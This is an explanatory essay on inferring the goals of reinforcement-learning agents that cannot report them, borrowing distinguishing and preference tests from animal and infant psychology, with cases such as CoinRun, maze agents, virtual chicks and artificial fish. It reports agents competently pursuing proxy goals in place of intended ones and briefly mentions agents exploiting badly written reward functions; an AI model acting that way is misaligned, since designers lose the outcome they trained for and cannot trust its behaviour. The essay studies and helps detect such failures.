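# Inferring the goals of AI agents that cannot report them: what tests from animal and infant psychology can show

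## What does it mean for an agent that cannot speak to have a goal?

Goal inference means using an agent's behaviour to work out what it acts to bring about. The quickest way to learn another adult's goal is to ask. Rats, pigeons and infants cannot answer, so psychologists have spent about a century designing experiments to infer their goals instead. Engineers now face the same difficulty with artificial agents that act skilfully in a physical or simulated body but have no language to report their goals. The two fields have long borrowed from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the main method for training such agents was inspired by research on animal learning, and in 2019 the Animal-AI Testbed, a collection of 300 tasks, began to put artificial agents through tests that psychologists had devised for animals.

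Agents that cannot report their goals include robot controllers, which turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands, and game agents, which turn a picture of the screen into moves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that steer a dot through mazes. *Intentional policy graphs* (2026) uses examples of agents that balance a pole on a cart, cook in a simulated kitchen and race cars. Some agents also learn to predict their surroundings, such as Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. Robots that talk also belong in this group if one component produces their sentences and another their movements. If someone asks such a robot why its arm put the cup on the shelf, the answer may be fluent, but the network that moved the arm did not compose it. At best, the answer repeats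 the instruction that network received, and the network may have learned to do something else in response to it.

### What training leaves behind

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and during training it also receives a number, the reward. The reward is computed by a reward function, which a designer usually writes by hand. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and in current agents it is a neural network. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm is designed to increase the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

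Many agents learn both a policy and a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Some learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it does. Model-based learning plans ahead using knowledge of what leads to what. Model-free learning relies instead on stored values for actions already tried. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* makes roughly this distinction, but warns that there is much confusion about both terms.

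An agent's goal can differ from what its reward function rewards. The reward function is part of the training setup, and the designer can switch it off after training without changing how the agent behaves. Rewards shaped the agent's network in the situations that happened to come up during training, but nothing in the procedure copies the reward function into the network.

### The CoinRun agent

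The experiment that made this concrete used CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, runs out of time after 1,000 steps or takes the coin, which is the only source of reward.

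In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still dodge enemies and clear obstacles, but it had never learned to head for the coin.

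Nobody could have predicted this from the reward function, because on every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end bring reward at the same moment. If the designers had rewarded reaching the end instead, the training algorithm would have received the same numbers and, from the same random start, produced the same network. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on which was easier for the network and the algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in such cases to learn a goal that uses simpler features than the intended one, or that brings reward more often along the way. They compare this to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about food and love.

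They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. A proxy goal earns full reward in training but differs from the intended goal. Goal misgeneralisation differs from exploiting a badly written reward function. An agent that does the latter scores high on the function as written without doing what its designers intended, whereas the CoinRun agent scored low on the same function that had trained it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the underlying condition, in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it.

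In a rerun of the experiment, the agent missed the moved coin less often than the story suggests. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. They also tested a policy that only moved right, jumped right or moved down and right, at random. It got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because a character that keeps going right runs into many coins. The remaining 3.63 points may reflect only skill at staying alive, and in one recorded level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues work partly for a company, Aligned AI, and wrote the paper to promote its remedy, but the control result does not depend on that remedy. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar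 control, with an invisible coin, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a coin-blind policy would. These results leave room for a weak pull towards the coin but rule out a strong one.

"The right-hand end" is ambiguous, because a level ends in a wall, and the agent could be aiming to reach the wall or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues examined the value function on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimated value rose sharply at the end of the level and peaked where the character stood against the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. If being at the wall were the goal, the agent should have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. So the policy and the value function had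 learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same rewards and shared much of one network. Anyone describing this agent's goal therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

Proxy goals can be objects as well as places. In another of their games, keys open chests and only the chests bring reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, though half the keys were useless. They behaved as if keys, once a means to reward, were worth collecting for their own sake. The shift to a proxy goal can also be partial. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to gather apples in a grid where monsters roamed and shields gave protection. Training runs lasted 25 steps and ended before the monsters were gone. In runs of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters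 and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it still gathered some apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between collecting shields only during danger and collecting them always.

By 2026, researchers had moved from asking whether such things happen to asking whether they can be predicted. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some with one target and most with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. Agents kept some preference for the features of their first target after training on the second, and where the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The mazes are deliberately simple, but the result shows that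 two agents can finish training under the same reward function and want different things, so an agent's current reward function is not enough to identify its goal.

### Tests that separate the candidates

A million perfect runs on the original CoinRun levels would not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because either goal would produce the same runs. Evidence can come only from a distinguishing test, a situation in which two candidate goals would lead to different actions. Moving the coin distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, but it can't show whether the agent is trying to reach the wall or just to move right. The permeable wall was needed to separate those two goals. Other candidates are always conceivable, and whether behaviour could ever narrow them to one is a separate dispute.

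*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level of a game can distinguish a true goal from a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other, so an observer can't tell which goal the mouse has. If the cheese is somewhere else that the mouse can reach, a mouse with the proxy goal could go to the corner and stay there, which would reveal the difference. But if walls seal off the cheese completely, the level is non-distinguishing even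 though the cheese and the corner are in different places, because every policy earns zero reward for cheese. Experimenters therefore need to make sure that the agent can reach the thing it may or may not want, as well as separating it from the proxy.

The same study explains why ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy even when some training levels are distinguishing. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy whose average return is within some tolerance ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training can therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. In the experiments, mice trained on a fixed mixture of levels kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing.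 In a variant where the proxy was a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent the failure. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure. Because the threshold varies, a designer can infer little about an agent's goal from knowing only that its training included some distinguishing situations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary, a second program that keeps selecting the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels until ignoring the cheese no longer yields a high return. In theory, a policy that minimises its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise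 within the given space of levels. In practice, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking mice in the corner task when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. The strongest method, which computed the best possible return exactly, did so at every non-zero share tried, down to one level in 100,000. With a cruder estimate of regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. The method also needs a reward function that is correct on the rare levels, which is hard to provide outside a game.

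### Incompetence or another goal?

An agent that does badly in a distinguishing test may be pursuing a different goal, or it may just be unable to act competently. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues report that when they altered the contrast of the images in CoinRun, the agent's ability to play broke down. That failure doesn't suggest that the agent had acquired a goal of standing still.

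Shah and colleagues describe one agent that failed in two contrasting ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although its observations included those penalties. The second failure was worse, because the agent's skill at navigating took its reward well below zero, while an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1.

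Telling the two apart in less obvious cases requires a criterion, and the studies offer different ones. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path. Under the first, the agent acts to maximise some unknown reward function, so they average over all candidates R, weighting each by its prior plausibility: p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R). Under the second, the agent is a "device", a fixed rule from what it senses to what it does, and they average over such rules in the same way. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, where the sum can be computed, paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location were millions of times more probable as the work of an agent than of a device. Aimless paths, which wandered until they hit on a familiar route, had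 about a 7 per cent probability of coming from an agent.

That is encouraging, but the researchers had generated the paths using rules designed to fit the categories, and they concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. They never ran it on CoinRun. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition formalises goal-directedness but leaves "low reward" undefined. This is somewhat relevant to an agent that still gets the coin in 59 per cent of levels, since it is unclear whether that counts as low reward.

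Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the test situation. They provisionally define an agent as capable if it would need little further training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. This requirement seems right. If an agent goes past the coin because its network doesn't detect coins in unfamiliar places, it has a perception problem, and it would be premature to call that a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere.

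Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the most practical check, which scores each trained policy three times. The policy's return on non-distinguishing levels shows whether it can play at all, and its return for cheese on distinguishing levels shows whether it does what the designers intended. The researchers then rescore the same runs as if the proxy had been the goal, with a point for reaching the corner or the dish, though no agent received such points in training. In the two cheese tasks, the policies played the non-distinguishing levels well under every training regime. Where their return for cheese collapsed on the distinguishing levels, their return for the proxy was high, whereas a lost mouse would have scored low on both. For keys and chests, no simple proxy score was available, so the researchers counted the keys each mouse was carrying, which is weaker evidence but supports the same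 conclusion.

Somebody has to guess the proxy before they can score it, so the check can miss a goal nobody thought of. An agent that competently pursues such a goal will score low on both measures and look incompetent. A low proxy score is therefore only weak evidence that the agent has no other goal, though a high one is good evidence that it does.

### What the word "goal" may claim

So far "goal" has meant little more than a good summary of what an agent does, and some researchers want no more than that. The classic defence of this view is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asks in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. Tracing its physical state is hopeless in practice, and even then such programs had become too complex for their own designers to follow. Dennett's solution is to assume that the machine has certain goals and certain information,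 and to work out the most rational move. He calls this the intentional stance. He thinks it is misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because the calculation is the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. Most of the work on goal misgeneralisation is close to this position. Shah and colleagues take their definition from it and state that the definition requires no inner representation of a goal and no desire. *Intentional policy graphs* treats an agent's "desires" as hypotheses that a human observer brings and must check against the behaviour.

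Without limits, Dennett's stance attributes goals too freely, since it lets us say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent is easier to justify, because its jumps, pauses and dodges differ from level to level and the goal of reaching the right-hand end unifies them. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, which suits agents that range from a pole balancer to a household robot.

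In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) describes a difficulty that every test of goals faces. Behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A mouse that walks away from cheese may not want it, or may not know it is there.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in a 1990 paper that an action should be explained by a goal only if experiments show that it came from both a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action would produce it. They restate and defend this view in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a rat that pulls a lever because it is hungry, wants food and expects food to follow. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the working version of this standard that laboratories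 have adopted. An action is goal-directed if it changes both when its consequences lose their value and when it stops causing them, and an action that fails this standard may be a habit.

Heyes and Dickinson show how behaviour can look purposeful but fail a test of whether it is. A pigeon learns that a small light signals food and starts to peck at it. The experimenter then arranges that any peck cancels the food. The pigeon pecks, gets nothing and eventually stops. The light is then followed by food again, so the pecking returns, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. If the bird pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have discouraged it, but instead this restarts the pecking. Nobody could have seen this by watching the bird in the original arrangement, where the light reliably meant food. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that behaviour which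 evolution has fitted to its usual surroundings will look rational there whatever produces it, so a test has to break the usual link between action and result. The same is true of behaviour fitted by training, as in CoinRun.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this demand. They argued that no single experiment can refute a belief or a desire, since one can always adjust some other assumption, and that the proposed methods neglect an animal's natural life. Heyes and Dickinson grant the first point and give their own example. Rats that have learned to work for sugar solution when hungry do not adjust their efforts when they become thirsty instead, unless they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A careless experimenter would conclude that the rats were not acting for the outcome, when they had simply never learned what the solution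 was worth to them when thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson also insist that if no result could ever count against a desire, ascribing one is uninformative. We would then be unable to explain how acting on a desire differs from a sunflower turning to the sun.

By this standard, it is unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a goal. It went right in all 114 trials with the permeable wall, which rules out the wall as its goal. It may act in order to get as far right as possible, but the result fits equally well with a policy that has learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way, without aiming at any outcome. The training was model-free, and Langosco and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their agent searches for ways to achieve an inner objective. Deciding between these explanations would require making moving right lead away from the right-hand end, or making the right-hand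 end worthless, and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

A usable definition has to cover both ends of this range. A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across changed circumstances, and that the agent acts to achieve. Distinguishing tests with a control for competence can establish the first half. Heyes and Dickinson care about the second half, which depends on "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from their 1990 paper.

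Neither half is about feelings. An agent can act for the sake of an outcome without enjoying success or minding failure, and Dennett was explicit that we can treat a chess computer as having goals whether or not it is conscious. Evidence that a robot will go to great lengths to reach its charging station is evidence about its goals, but it does not settle whether anything is pleasant or painful for the robot.

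## What does the agent choose when it can have either of two things?

The simplest way to find out what a subject wants when it cannot tell us is to offer it two things and see which it takes. Researchers have used these preference tests to study which bedding laboratory mice prefer and which scents attract giraffes. In a T-maze, the animal walks up a corridor that forks, with a different option at the end of each branch. The experimenter records which branch it enters first or where it spends more time. In a two-bottle test, the animal can drink from either bottle, and the experimenter measures how much it drinks from each.

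Most of the effort in a preference test goes into making sure that the choice depends only on the two things offered. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, tested eleven mice that lived together in one cage. A gate let one mouse at a time into a separate chamber with the drinks, so that no mouse could guard a bottle or drive another away. A chip under the skin identified each visitor, and a sensor registered its licks. Before the tests, the mice had each liquid by itself for 24 hours so that they would know what they were choosing between. Each test then offered two liquids in two corners of the chamber for 24 hours, and for another 24 hours with the corners swapped. Without the swap, a mouse that always went to the same corner would seem to strongly prefer whatever liquid was there. The researchers also tested six macaques, which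 had 15 minutes with two bottles. The researchers covered the bottles with a cloth until the test began and moved the other monkeys out of sight.

Even a reasonable design can miss a real preference. In a T-maze experiment that Pfefferle and colleagues describe, mice could walk to almond milk or to apple juice. Earlier tests had indicated that these mice strongly preferred almond milk, yet in the maze they visited both branches equally often and rarely drank anything. An even split can mean that the subject is indifferent or that it isn't choosing between the options at all, and the fact that the mice rarely drank suggests the second explanation. An even split therefore means little unless the experimenter has checked that the subject will take the options offered in that apparatus, just as a failed distinguishing test means little unless the agent has shown that it can play the game.

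### Turning choices into a scale

If an experimenter compares more than two things by offering them all at once, the options affect one another. Mice, for example, drink more in total when they have more bottles to choose from. Pfefferle and colleagues therefore recommend testing things two at a time. For n things this takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, which is 10 for five liquids and 276 for 24 objects.

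The results give a ranking only if the choices are transitive, meaning that a subject that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which six give an order and two form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The intransitivity ratio is the share of sets of three options that form a circle. Longer circles need no separate count, because each contains at least one circle of three. Pfefferle and colleagues pair this ratio with the consensus error, which measures disagreement between subjects. It is 0 per cent if all subjects choose alike and 100 per cent if, for every pair of options, half the subjects choose each one.

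The mice did well on both measures when the liquids were very different. Offered almond milk, apple juice, water, dilute acid and bitter quinine, they produced no circles and a consensus error of 16 per cent. When they were offered water, weak salt water, dilute acid and two weak sugar solutions, the consensus error was 85 per cent and 32 per cent of the triples were circles. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce circles 25 per cent of the time, so these choices were no more orderly than chance. The calculation still ranked the liquids, placing the weaker sugar solution above the stronger one. Because it produces a ranking from any set of choices, a ranking of an agent's preferences is hard to trust without a count of the choices that contradict it.

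A ranking gives an order but no distances. For those, most researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score, and if a and b are the scores of A and B, then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

In AI research, Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that a subject takes better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. If options A and B have scores a and b, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(a − b), so only the difference between the scores matters. Chess ratings also convert differences in score into odds in this way.

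Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, which makes it testable. If a subject takes A over B 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 70 per cent of the time (odds of 7 to 3), the odds of A over C should be 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1. The subject should therefore take A over C about 90 per cent of the time. Offering it a choice between A and C tests whether a single scale of value can describe the subject.

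If the subject took A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of three scores would fit. It might be judging different pairs by different features, such as sweetness in one and smell in another. Its wants might have changed between tests, as a thirsty animal's do once it has drunk. Or its errors might be unrelated to how much it values the options. For example, a subject that always ranks A above B above C but picks at random in two trials out of five will take the better option 80 per cent of the time in every pair, whereas the formula predicts 94 per cent for A over C. Anyone using the scale would then mistake a constant error rate for closeness in value. If C beat A most of the time, the choices would form a circle, and even a rough ranking would be impossible.

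For the five very different liquids, Pfefferle and colleagues report scores as "worth values" that add up to 1: 0.52 for almond milk, 0.30 for apple juice, 0.15 for water, 0.02 for acid and 0.01 for quinine. The ratio of two scores gives the model's odds that one liquid will be preferred to the other, so almond milk should beat apple juice 63 per cent of the time. Pfefferle and colleagues present the gaps between scores as a measure of how strong the preferences are. But they had first reduced each mouse's drinking to which of the two liquids it preferred, so the 63 per cent is the share of mice expected to prefer almond milk. Even a weak preference would produce a wide gap if all the mice shared it. To learn how strongly any one mouse prefers a drink, an experimenter has to make that drink harder to get.

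In humans, researchers can check a scale built from choices against independent ratings. Pfefferle and colleagues showed people seven photographs in all 21 pairs and had them pick the one in each pair that evoked more positive feelings. The resulting scale had a rank correlation of 0.96 with ratings of the same pictures by about a hundred other people. This is good evidence that the method works for subjects who understand the task, but nobody can run the same check on a mouse or a maze agent.

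### Maze agents with two objects to choose from

Brown and Young applied the same scale to their maze agents. In training, an agent saw an image of an 8-by-8 maze with one target, such as a red cross. It gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible targets, and the researchers trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then copied these agents and trained each copy on a second target for another 3 million steps, which added 96 agents.

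For the preference test, the researchers put two objects in each maze. They used 24 kinds of object, including a colour and two shapes that had never been targets, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs, or 27,600 per agent. They used new mazes with random positions, which served the same purpose as swapping the bottles. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

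Training had not rewarded these 108 agents for orderly choices, since they had never had two objects to choose between. Their choices could have been aimless or circular, but they were orderly enough for the fitted scores to predict the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of unseen pairs. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze, and it excludes pairs in which the two shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Predicting the size of a preference is harder than predicting its direction, but the formula did fairly well at that too, with predicted shares off by about 9 points on average.

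To find out how much each feature mattered, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that had it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross mattered most of all, and black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses of any colour, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects of any shape. Both had received a reward for reaching a red object of a particular shape, so the reward function does not explain this difference. The cause is probably the agents' convolutional network, a type of image-processing network that other researchers had already found to favour shape over colour.

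Agents could keep strong preferences from their first target. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although its second round of training had rewarded neither. When the two targets shared a feature, the old preference interfered with learning a new one. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Its preference for red was already enough to bring it to the new target, so it had little left to learn about shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

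### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young used these regularities to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, without looking at any of its choices. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the test. An object's value, v, is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that depend on the object's colour and shape. When the object is alone in the maze, the model agent reaches it with probability exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)), and otherwise ends the episode with nothing.

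The method simulates training on a red cross by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make reaching a red cross more likely. A term that favours some randomness stops the process once the red cross reaches a fixed value. Objects that share a feature with the target also gain value, and they gain more if the network picks up that feature easily. Training on a second target starts from the numbers produced by training on the first, which is how old preferences survive. Brown and Young fitted the weights, the stopping value and the starting point to the agents' recorded choices, using 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents.

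With the published numbers, an agent trained only on a red cross ends up with a value of 1.43 for a red cross, about 0.57 for a blue cross and about −0.94 for a red diamond. The value for the blue cross is 1.51 higher than the value for the red diamond, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the agent should choose the blue cross over the red diamond 82 per cent of the time.

Across all agents, the method identified the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs with a clear difference, or 79 per cent if episodes in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. Its error was barely higher for agents whose choices were not used to fit it. A version fitted only to agents with one target also did much better than guessing on agents with two. When Brown and Young gave the method only an agent's latest target, accuracy fell from 88 to 77 per cent, which confirms that earlier training matters. Ignoring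 the order of the two targets lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, so order explains little of the overall variation, despite its striking effects in some agents.

This is the best evidence so far that a designer could forecast an agent's preferences before testing it, but the setting made forecasting easier. Every object combined one colour with one shape, and all the agents had the same kind of network and training algorithm. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ by chance.

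### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

Luck mattered a great deal in an earlier experiment that compared artificial agents with newly hatched chicks. Chicks imprint, which means they form a lasting attachment to the first conspicuous moving thing they see. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) built on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with a screen at each end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth on a screen. Pak and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 artificial agents in it. An artificial animal passes a newborn embodied Turing test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real animal.

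One of three algorithms rewarded each agent for novelty, not for approaching the object. Intrinsic Curiosity rewarded an agent for failing to predict what it would see next. Random Network Distillation rewarded it for failing to predict how a fixed random network would respond to an image, and Contrastive Curiosity for seeing images that differed from earlier ones. After a million steps, the researchers switched off both reward and learning and let each agent choose between a screen showing the familiar object and a blank one.

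The chicks spent 88 per cent of their time by the object, and all of them had imprinted. The agents averaged 59 per cent, and only 37 per cent of them had imprinted. Their average varied widely by algorithm, from 67 per cent for Intrinsic Curiosity to 59 for Random Network Distillation and 50, which is no preference, for Contrastive Curiosity. Agents with the same algorithm and surroundings also ended up behaving quite differently, although they differed only in their random starting weights and in what they happened to experience. A tester who generalised from one agent to others of the same kind would therefore often have been wrong, while generalising from one chick to the others would have been fairly safe.

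Because the experimenters chose the reward, we can compare what a preference test suggests about these agents with what training rewarded. An observer of the blank-screen trials would conclude that about a third of the agents wanted the object. However, none of them had ever been rewarded simply for being near it. In a white room where only one thing moved, going to the object was a good way to get changing images, and some agents learned to go there. The test therefore identified something the agents had learned to approach, but an observer could not have inferred from it that training rewarded novelty.

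Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, gave similar agents a much more direct reward, equal at each step to the fraction of the agent's field of view that the object filled. Nearly all of these agents approached the object when the alternative was a blank screen, as did many of the agents that had learned from novelty. Quite different rewards can therefore lead to the same choice, so nobody could infer the reward function from that choice.

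### Which feature does the agent want?

When one screen is blank, a preference for the other could be a response to the object, its colour, its motion or just the presence of something to look at. To narrow this down, Pak and colleagues also ran trials with an object on each screen. One screen showed the familiar object, usually from an angle the subject had never seen. The other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the angle at which the familiar one had appeared during rearing. Compared pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was usually more similar to what the subject had seen during rearing.

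In these trials, 87 per cent of the chicks favoured the object they knew. Only 5 per cent of the agents did, which could be due to chance, while 21 per cent favoured the unfamiliar object. Pak and colleagues conclude that the agents that favoured the unfamiliar object had become attached to a particular view. That is plausible, but the agents were rewarded for novelty, so they may have chosen the object because it was new. A third object that was both unfamiliar and a poor match for that view would have helped to separate the two explanations.

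Garimella and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test. They raised each chick and each agent with one object turning in front of one background picture, then showed it the familiar object and a new one on every combination of familiar and new backgrounds. The chicks chose the familiar object whatever was behind it, but the agents' choices depended heavily on the background. When both objects had the familiar background, or both had a new one, the agents divided their time about evenly between the objects. Their reward had depended only on the object, and when the alternative was a blank screen, they had behaved like agents that wanted it. But the background had always accompanied the object in training, and the agents had never learned to tell the two apart. As with the CoinRun agent, there were two candidate goals, here the object and the background, and the blank-screen test could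 not distinguish between them.

The agents still followed the background when Garimella and colleagues gave them larger networks, a short-term memory, ten times as much training or an artificial retina that responded to motion. Agents given visual networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of images also followed the background, even though parts of those networks separated the object from it. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had difficulty working out which of the available features to use. If they are right, an agent's failure to choose an object does not show that its network can't detect the object.

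Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the features an agent responds to depend on what it has seen. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, studied transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. Before training, the transformers grouped objects by colour. After learning from many different views of the world, all but the smallest grouped them by shape, even when they had seen only one object, in a virtual chick's chamber. When the researchers restricted the range of views, the preference for shape did not develop. The networks processed images but made no choices, so the study does not show what an agent built on them would pursue. But it means that Brown and Young's finding that shape outweighs colour may not carry over to agents with other networks or more limited experience.

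Experimenters can deal with this problem by varying one feature at a time, as Brown and Young did with colour and shape. That works in a maze whose objects have two features each. But a cup on a kitchen shelf has a colour, a shape, a position, a weight and a usual place beside the other cups, and a robot trained to fetch it may have learned to seek any combination of these. Nobody can test every pair of objects either, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

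### Wanted for itself, or for what it brings?

Even when the experimenter knows which feature the agent responds to, the agent may approach the thing only because it leads to something else, as a shopper goes to a cash machine for the cash. The clearest illustration comes from artificial fish. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, raised four orange fish together in one virtual tank and four blue fish in another. Like Pak's agents, the fish were rewarded only for novel or unpredictable experience. The researchers then stopped all learning, put each fish between an orange group and a blue group, and measured where it spent its time.

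Most of the artificial fish spent almost all their time with the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish in a comparable experiment spent about 62 per cent of their time with the familiar kind. When the researchers put all eight artificial fish in one tank, the fish split into an orange group and a blue group. The reward function did not include company or colour, though an observer would naturally say that these fish wanted the company of their own kind.

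McGraw and colleagues think that the fish learned to follow one another because other fish were the least predictable things in the tank. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, had proposed the same explanation for virtual birds, which also formed groups when rewarded for failed predictions. Two control experiments with the fish support this explanation. When the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, the preference for familiar fish weakened. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

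But these controls test how the preference arose, not what the fish are after now. A fish might go to its groupmates because its network still treats them as a source of unpredictable images. Or approaching orange might have become a goal in itself, much as the agents in the game with keys and chests went on collecting keys they could not use. Strangers should be at least as unpredictable as groupmates, but the fish had never met strangers during training and could learn nothing new during the test, so they had no way to find this out. Their preference for familiar colours therefore doesn't favour the second explanation over the first. A choice between two groups can't tell us which explanation is right. The experimenter would have to make the groupmates predictable and see whether the fish still approached them.

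### What is missing from the menu

A preference test compares only the options the experimenter offers. The mice got all their liquid in the test chamber, so a mouse offered only quinine and dilute acid had to drink one of them or go thirsty. Its choice showed which it disliked less. Mice preferred apple juice to both, but a test with only quinine and acid could not have shown that.

Brown and Young reduced this problem by counting "neither" as an option alongside the objects and setting its score at zero. A negative score therefore means that the agent is more likely to leave an object alone than to reach it. The scores were negative on average. The agents had clear preferences among the objects but mostly did not collect them. Without the count of "neither" episodes, an agent that reached A 80 times and B 20 times would look the same as one that reached A eight times, B twice and neither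 in the other 90 episodes, even though the second agent may want something else or be lost.

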